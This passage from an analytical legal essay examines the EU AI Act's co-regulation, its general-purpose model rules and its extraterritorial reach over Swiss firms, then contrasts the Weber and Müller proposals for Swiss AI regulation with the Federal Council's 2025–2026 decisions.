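The Commission originally wanted to link the start of the duties to the readiness of standards and other support. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. This matters for co-regulation because, under the Commission's plan, a committee could have delayed a statute by not finishing its work. Now the duties will apply even if some standards are missing, and a company without a standard to follow will have to show compliance in another way. The Commission can also write "common specifications", which are substitute rules with a similar legal effect.

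Systems already on the market get further relief. If the software company sells its ranking program before 2 December 2027, it can generally keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. That gives companies a reason to launch early and put off major redesigns, including ones that would make a program fairer.

### General-purpose models

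The Act relies on another kind of co-regulation for general-purpose AI models. Weber's 2021 and 2022 articles predate these rules, and his 2024 editorial does not discuss them, so applying his arguments to them is an inference.

The proposal had no separate rules for such models, because it sorted systems by their intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. This works for a program sold to rank job applications. But a large language model can rank applications, write poems or summarise court files, and its maker may not intend any one of these uses. If only the intended use counted, the company that knows the model best could have hardly any duties.

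The legislators therefore added Articles 51 to 56, which apply to the model itself. Suppose the software company builds the next version of its program on another firm's language model. The company is still the provider of the high-risk system, but the model's maker must give it documentation on what the model can and cannot do, so that the company can meet its own duties. The maker must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

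Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures or misuse could cause serious harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and stays below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same data needs 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold.

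The threshold is easy to check, but it measures the computation used to train a model, not the harm the model can do. A smaller model can become very capable through better data or by learning from a larger model's outputs. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and lets the provider of a model above it argue that the model poses none. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

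A code of practice, published in July 2025 about two months late, spells out these duties. Independent experts drafted it in under a year, with input from more than 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. This process is much closer to Weber's model than the standards committee's is, and it suggests that soft law can be quick and inclusive when the procedure is lighter.

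The code is quite specific. Commitment 8, for example, requires companies to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment by its wording, context and purpose, as a lawyer would interpret a statute. This fits Weber's observation that soft law is moving towards hard law.

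The code's legal effect is weaker than that of a harmonised standard. A provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it creates no presumption of conformity. The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a binding act. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. Companies may decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show by other means that they comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply.

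## What Weber advised for Switzerland and its firms

The AI Act also applies to some firms outside the EU, so a Swiss company may have to follow it whatever the Swiss Parliament decides. Weber based the advice in his 2022 article on this. He wanted rules that suit Switzerland without making it harder for Swiss firms to sell to EU customers.

### When the Act applies to a Swiss firm

Weber writes in the main text that anyone who offers AI to consumers in the EU must observe the proposal's rules. In his footnote on Article 2(1), he states more exactly that the rules apply if someone uses the system or its output in the EU. The footnote is the better guide because Article 2(1) never required that the AI be offered to consumers, and the buyers of some systems, such as recruitment software, are employers.

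The adopted article keeps this structure and adds general-purpose models. Fischer (2025) explains in *Noch eine extraterritoriale EU-Verordnung?* that the article covers providers anywhere in the world that place a system on the EU market or put it into service there. It also covers foreign providers and deployers if someone uses the system's output in the EU.

Suppose the software company with the CV-screening program, which is a high-risk system, has its office in Zurich.

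In the first case, the company sells the program to an employer in Munich. This places a system on the EU market, so the company has all the duties of a provider and must also appoint a representative in the EU. The Munich employer is the deployer.

In the second case, the program stays in Zurich. An employer in Milan sends its job applications to the company, which returns a ranking. Nobody has placed the program on the EU market, but the Act applies because the employer uses the program's output in Milan. Recital 22, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes almost the same situation, in which an EU company hires a foreign contractor for work that a high-risk system performs. Fischer reads the recital as an attempt to stop companies from moving such work abroad to avoid the Act. It is less clear how every duty would work here. For example, a foreign provider must appoint its representative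 before it makes a system available on the EU market, but this company never makes its system available there.

In the third case, only employers in Switzerland use the program, for jobs in Switzerland. The Act does not apply, and Fischer thinks this holds even if some applicants live in the EU, as long as the employer uses the output only in Switzerland. Swiss law still applies. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, mentions the Data Protection Act and the Gender Equality Act, which prohibits discriminatory hiring, including by biased AI.

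The "output used in the Union" test is still partly unclear. Article 2(1)(c) covers any use of the output in the EU, while recital 22 refers to output that is *intended* for use there. Fischer thinks that accidental use should not be enough to meet the test. He gives the example of an American company that publishes AI-based analyses of the US stock market, which a subscriber in the EU uses to trade on European exchanges. Some authors also read a minimum threshold into the word "intended". Fischer found no published practice on the question in February 2025 and expected clarification from the European AI Board, which brings together the member states.

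The third case could easily run into this problem. A recruiter might open the ranking at home in Konstanz, just across the German border, which looks accidental. The link to Germany would be harder to call accidental if the program itself wrote rejection emails to applicants there. Fischer thinks a Swiss bank falls under the Act if it sends AI-generated advertising to prospective customers in the EU.

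Public bodies can also fall under the Act. Müller gave the example of a chatbot on a Swiss federal website that informs Swiss citizens living in the EU. Under the proposal, the administration would have had to tell them they were dealing with a machine. She also noted an exception for foreign authorities that use AI under law-enforcement agreements with the EU, such as Switzerland's agreement with Europol.

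### From a dense horizontal law to a framework law

Weber thought the proposal was too dense, partly because of its horizontal design. Horizontal rules prevent fragmentation, so the Zurich company would face the same requirements whether it sold to supermarkets, banks or hospitals. But they can hardly take account of differences between industries. Vertical rules can be tailored to each industry, and Weber points out that the health sector does not necessarily need the same requirements as the car industry.

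Weber finds a precedent in Swiss financial law. The Swiss authorities tried to replace separate laws for banks, insurers and investment funds with horizontal ones. They partly succeeded, but several of the old laws had to stay in force because the industries needed their own rules. The precedent supports a mix of horizontal and vertical regulation better than purely vertical regulation.

Weber's alternative is to ask first which situations need new rules. The Federal Council had done this for distributed ledger technology (DLT), the shared record-keeping behind blockchains. Liechtenstein passed a comprehensive blockchain law, but the Federal Council decided against one. In November 2019 it proposed changing individual laws only where they left gaps or obstructed the technology. Parliament unanimously passed these changes, known as the DLT Act. Weber edited a book on Swiss blockchain law with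 Hans Kuhn in 2021.

For AI, Weber suggested a framework law, the "Federal Act on the Adaptation of Federal Law to Developments in Artificial Intelligence", which would bring together amendments to existing laws. He expected it to go further than the DLT Act, since some topics might need entirely new laws. He wanted the state to set only the framework and leave the rest to soft law, because he expected further problems to appear over the following months and years.

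The term "framework law" covers two different kinds of law here. A framework law usually sets out principles and leaves the details to others, which gives industry associations room to write rules. The DLT Act, however, is a package of amendments with no general principles for blockchains. Weber wants both general and specific provisions in his AI law but doesn't say what the general ones would be. The list of amendments for AI would probably also be much longer than the DLT Act's, because blockchains raised questions mainly in financial and commercial law, whereas AI is used in nearly every field.

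Weber also drew on the idea of a framework convention, which the Council of Europe's committee on AI had raised in December 2020. He liked that it would leave member states, including Switzerland, considerable freedom.

### Five topics and two possible exceptions

Weber names five topics on which Swiss legislators should consider acting:

- Non-discrimination and fairness. He calls this probably the most central challenge. The constitution guarantees equal treatment, but he wants the law to bind private companies more than it does now.
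- Transparency and explainability. People should be able to follow the logic of a decision, at a level that fits their understanding and the importance of the decision. He considers a labelling duty and a public register of the AI systems that authorities use. He would limit disclosure for predictive policing, so that the police do not have to reveal their plans.
- Manipulation. He thinks the existing rules on defamation, personality rights and unfair competition can deal with most cases, though the Unfair Competition Act might need a more specific provision.
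- Data protection and data security. The revised Data Protection Act already deals with automated decisions and impact assessments, so he sees more work in applying the law than in extending it. For security, he raises the possibility of a general IT security law, and he would let private organisations develop suitable standards.
- Liability. Swiss product liability law was designed for physical goods. Weber mentions two options: liability without fault for particular sectors, or a general version combined with compulsory insurance. In May 2026, Chambers still described it as unsettled whether stand-alone AI software counts as a "product".

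For discrimination by private parties and for IT security, Weber thinks legislators should examine whether a comprehensive horizontal law would be better than scattered amendments. On discrimination, his reason is that legislators could hardly amend so many existing laws one by one.

The third case shows why discrimination might need its own law. If the program marks down women for career gaps, the Gender Equality Act helps them. An applicant marked down for a foreign-sounding name has much weaker protection against a private employer, because Switzerland has no general anti-discrimination law for the private sector.

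Although Weber prefers sector-specific rules, most of his list is horizontal. Data protection, personality rights and unfair competition law apply to every industry, and so would both possible general laws. He asks for detailed vertical rules only in health law, and for a mixture of horizontal and vertical rules in liability law. His approach therefore differs from the EU's mainly in that he wants fewer new rules and would put most of them into existing laws.

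### Equivalence and the advantage of lighter rules

Weber wants Swiss rules to be compatible with EU law so that Swiss products do not face greater difficulty entering the EU market. But he argues that the rules can be equivalent without being identical. His model is data protection, where Swiss law allows companies to send personal data to a country whose law offers adequate protection, even if its principles differ from Swiss ones. He also advises Switzerland not to give up the competitive advantage of having fewer rules too quickly, partly because many AI customers are outside the EU.

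The comparison with data protection is weaker for market access. Under the GDPR, the Commission can declare another country's law adequate, and companies can then send personal data there without further safeguards. The AI Act has no such procedure. Even if Switzerland copied the Act word for word, the Zurich company would still have to carry out the conformity assessment and attach the CE marking before selling its program in Munich.

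Swiss makers of medical devices ran into this problem in May 2021. Switzerland had aligned its rules with the EU's new regulation on medical devices, but the EU had not agreed to update its mutual recognition agreement with Switzerland. From then on, Swiss manufacturers needed a representative in the EU. Equivalent rules make such an agreement easier to reach, but they do not replace it. *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, an article from the Bern University of Applied Sciences, also says only that adopting the EU approach could ease access to the EU market, and that it would mean dense regulation in Switzerland.

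The competitive advantage also looks smaller than Weber suggests. Even with light Swiss rules, the Zurich company must meet the EU requirements for its sales in Munich. Outside the EU, those light rules give it little advantage over EU competitors, because a provider's duties under the AI Act depend mainly on where it sells the system. A Munich firm that sold a similar program only in Brazil would not have to meet the high-risk requirements for it.

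Müller expected many companies that sell in both Switzerland and the EU to build a single version that follows the EU rules, because separate versions would be impossible or too expensive. The savings from separate Swiss rules would then go mostly to firms without EU customers. Swiss rules that were equivalent to the EU's but not identical could even add costs for exporters, for instance by requiring a second set of documents.

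Swiss firms have some influence on the technical side of the EU rules. According to Chambers, the Swiss Association for Standardization coordinates Swiss participation in European AI standards. It invited comments on the draft quality management standard until 30 May 2026.

### Müller's critique

In the other lead article of the same issue, Müller also advises Switzerland against simply following the EU. AI is used for everything from factory conveyor belts to decisions on social benefits, and she fears that a horizontal law would not take enough account of context. Like Weber, she would close specific gaps with a mixture of general and sector-specific rules. But her criticism of the proposal is the opposite of Weber's, because she thinks it protects people too little. She states that she also campaigns for these positions at AlgorithmWatch.

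Müller doubts that a law designed for the internal market can protect fundamental rights effectively when it relies on technical solutions, standards and self-assessment. Civil society groups find it hard to take part in standardisation, while large technology companies can pay teams of lawyers to follow the details. This is a problem for Weber's idea of co-regulation, which depends on all affected groups having a say.

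She also questions whether legislators can assign systems to risk categories in advance, since the risk depends on the purpose and context of each use. She proposes a quick first check for warning signs, followed by transparency duties that increase with the number of signs. She adds that the high-risk list legitimises uses that society has not yet debated. Under the proposed Act, a company that met the requirements could let a machine rank job applicants before the public had decided whether it wanted this.

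Weber wanted to reserve bans for the gravest risks, because a ban takes products off the market. Müller found the proposed bans too narrow, because the police could still identify demonstrators afterwards from recorded video and EU companies could still sell live identification systems to foreign police forces. She also objected that the ban on manipulation depended on physical or psychological harm, because what matters from a fundamental rights perspective is the interference itself.

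She argues that better training data are not enough to prevent discrimination, because unfair results can also come from the assumptions people build into a model or from feedback loops. For example, if the CV-screening program learns from hiring decisions that followed its own earlier rankings, it may keep repeating the same mistake.

Müller wanted users of AI systems to assess the effects beforehand and record their use in the EU database. She also wanted affected people to be able to get an explanation, complain to an authority and refuse to be subject to a system that breaks the rules. She thought the Commission's estimate of 1 to 25 full-time supervisory posts per member state was clearly too low. The adopted Act meets some of these demands by providing for impact assessments, a right to an explanation and complaints to a market surveillance authority.

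She called on Switzerland to act quickly and criticised the Federal Council for waiting. She and Weber both favour stronger protection against discrimination by private actors and see a use for public registers of government AI. She also wants to ban biometric recognition in public spaces, whereas Weber names only its use for mass surveillance as something that might be banned.

### Weber's view in 2024

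At the end of 2023, the Federal Council announced that an overview of the legal questions would follow by December 2024. In a July 2024 editorial, Weber called this a "rather leisurely pace" but saw a possible advantage, because Switzerland could learn from foreign experience. He still saw no need for a comprehensive AI law and recommended specific amendments, "mainly vertical, sometimes also horizontal". He thus gave sector rules more weight than he had in his 2022 list.

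Waiting has already spared Switzerland some work, because a Swiss copy of the 2024 text would probably have needed changes after the EU amended it in July 2026. But the Swiss government plans to consult on its draft before the EU's postponed duties for uses such as recruitment begin, so the draft could not yet draw on practical experience with those duties.

In a separate article in the same special issue, Weber argues that existing data protection law, properly interpreted and applied, can solve most of the data protection problems that AI causes. He took the same position in 2022. Much depends on the interpretation, though. The Swiss duty to inform people about automated decisions covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, so a rejected job applicant may get no such notice if a recruiter looked even briefly at the machine's ranking first.

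### What the Federal Council decided

On 12 February 2025, the Federal Council decided against a Swiss counterpart to the AI Act. According to *Swiss AI Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Homburger, the Council chose to implement the Council of Europe's AI convention through limited changes to existing laws. These changes should be sector-specific where possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. The government also wanted compatibility with EU rules and no "Swiss finish", meaning extra burdens that competitors in the EU do not have. The decision followed an overview by the Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM), *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025).

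The convention, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024, requires states to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not itself ban any uses. Wenger Vieli's *Swiss AI Regulation Takes Shape* notes that each country decides how to implement it, and that Switzerland intends to use this freedom. Switzerland signed on 27 March 2025 but must adapt its laws before ratifying.

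As of December 2026, Switzerland has no dedicated AI law, and the government has not yet published a draft. It had planned to start the public consultation by the end of 2026, but the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) now gives spring 2027 on its page *Artificial intelligence*. The draft will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment.

On 28 October 2026, the Federal Council took note of an interim report. According to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*, the government published an overview of measures in individual sectors, based on a survey of all federal offices. It also published a guide to help associations and companies write voluntary AI codes.

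Much of this matches Weber's proposal, which also favoured targeted amendments over a comprehensive law, compatibility with the EU and a role for soft law. Lenz & Staehelin's *Switzerland outlines regulatory approach to artificial intelligence* adds that Switzerland will consider co-regulation. But there is no evidence that Weber influenced the decision. The Federal Council had used targeted amendments for blockchains before he recommended them for AI, and Weber noted that researchers led by the Zurich law professor Florent Thouvenin had supported a similar approach in November 2021.

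The topics announced for the draft also differ from Weber's five. They leave out liability, manipulation and IT security. In Weber's 2024 special issue, the law professor Isabelle Wildhaber argued that reforming the product safety and product liability laws should be a priority. The draft will also cover supervision and risk assessment, which Weber's list does not include. He wanted Swiss law to concentrate more on preventing harms such as discrimination and manipulation than on compliance with risk-based standards. A broad duty to assess risks would move Switzerland closer to the EU model he criticised.

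It is also unclear how far the draft will bind private companies. Chambers points out that the convention applies primarily to the state and leaves the scope of private-sector rules uncertain. The draft will contain non-discrimination provisions, but they may not amount to the general law for private companies that Weber had in mind. If they bind only public authorities, they will not help an applicant who gets a lower score from a Swiss supermarket chain's program because of a foreign-sounding name.
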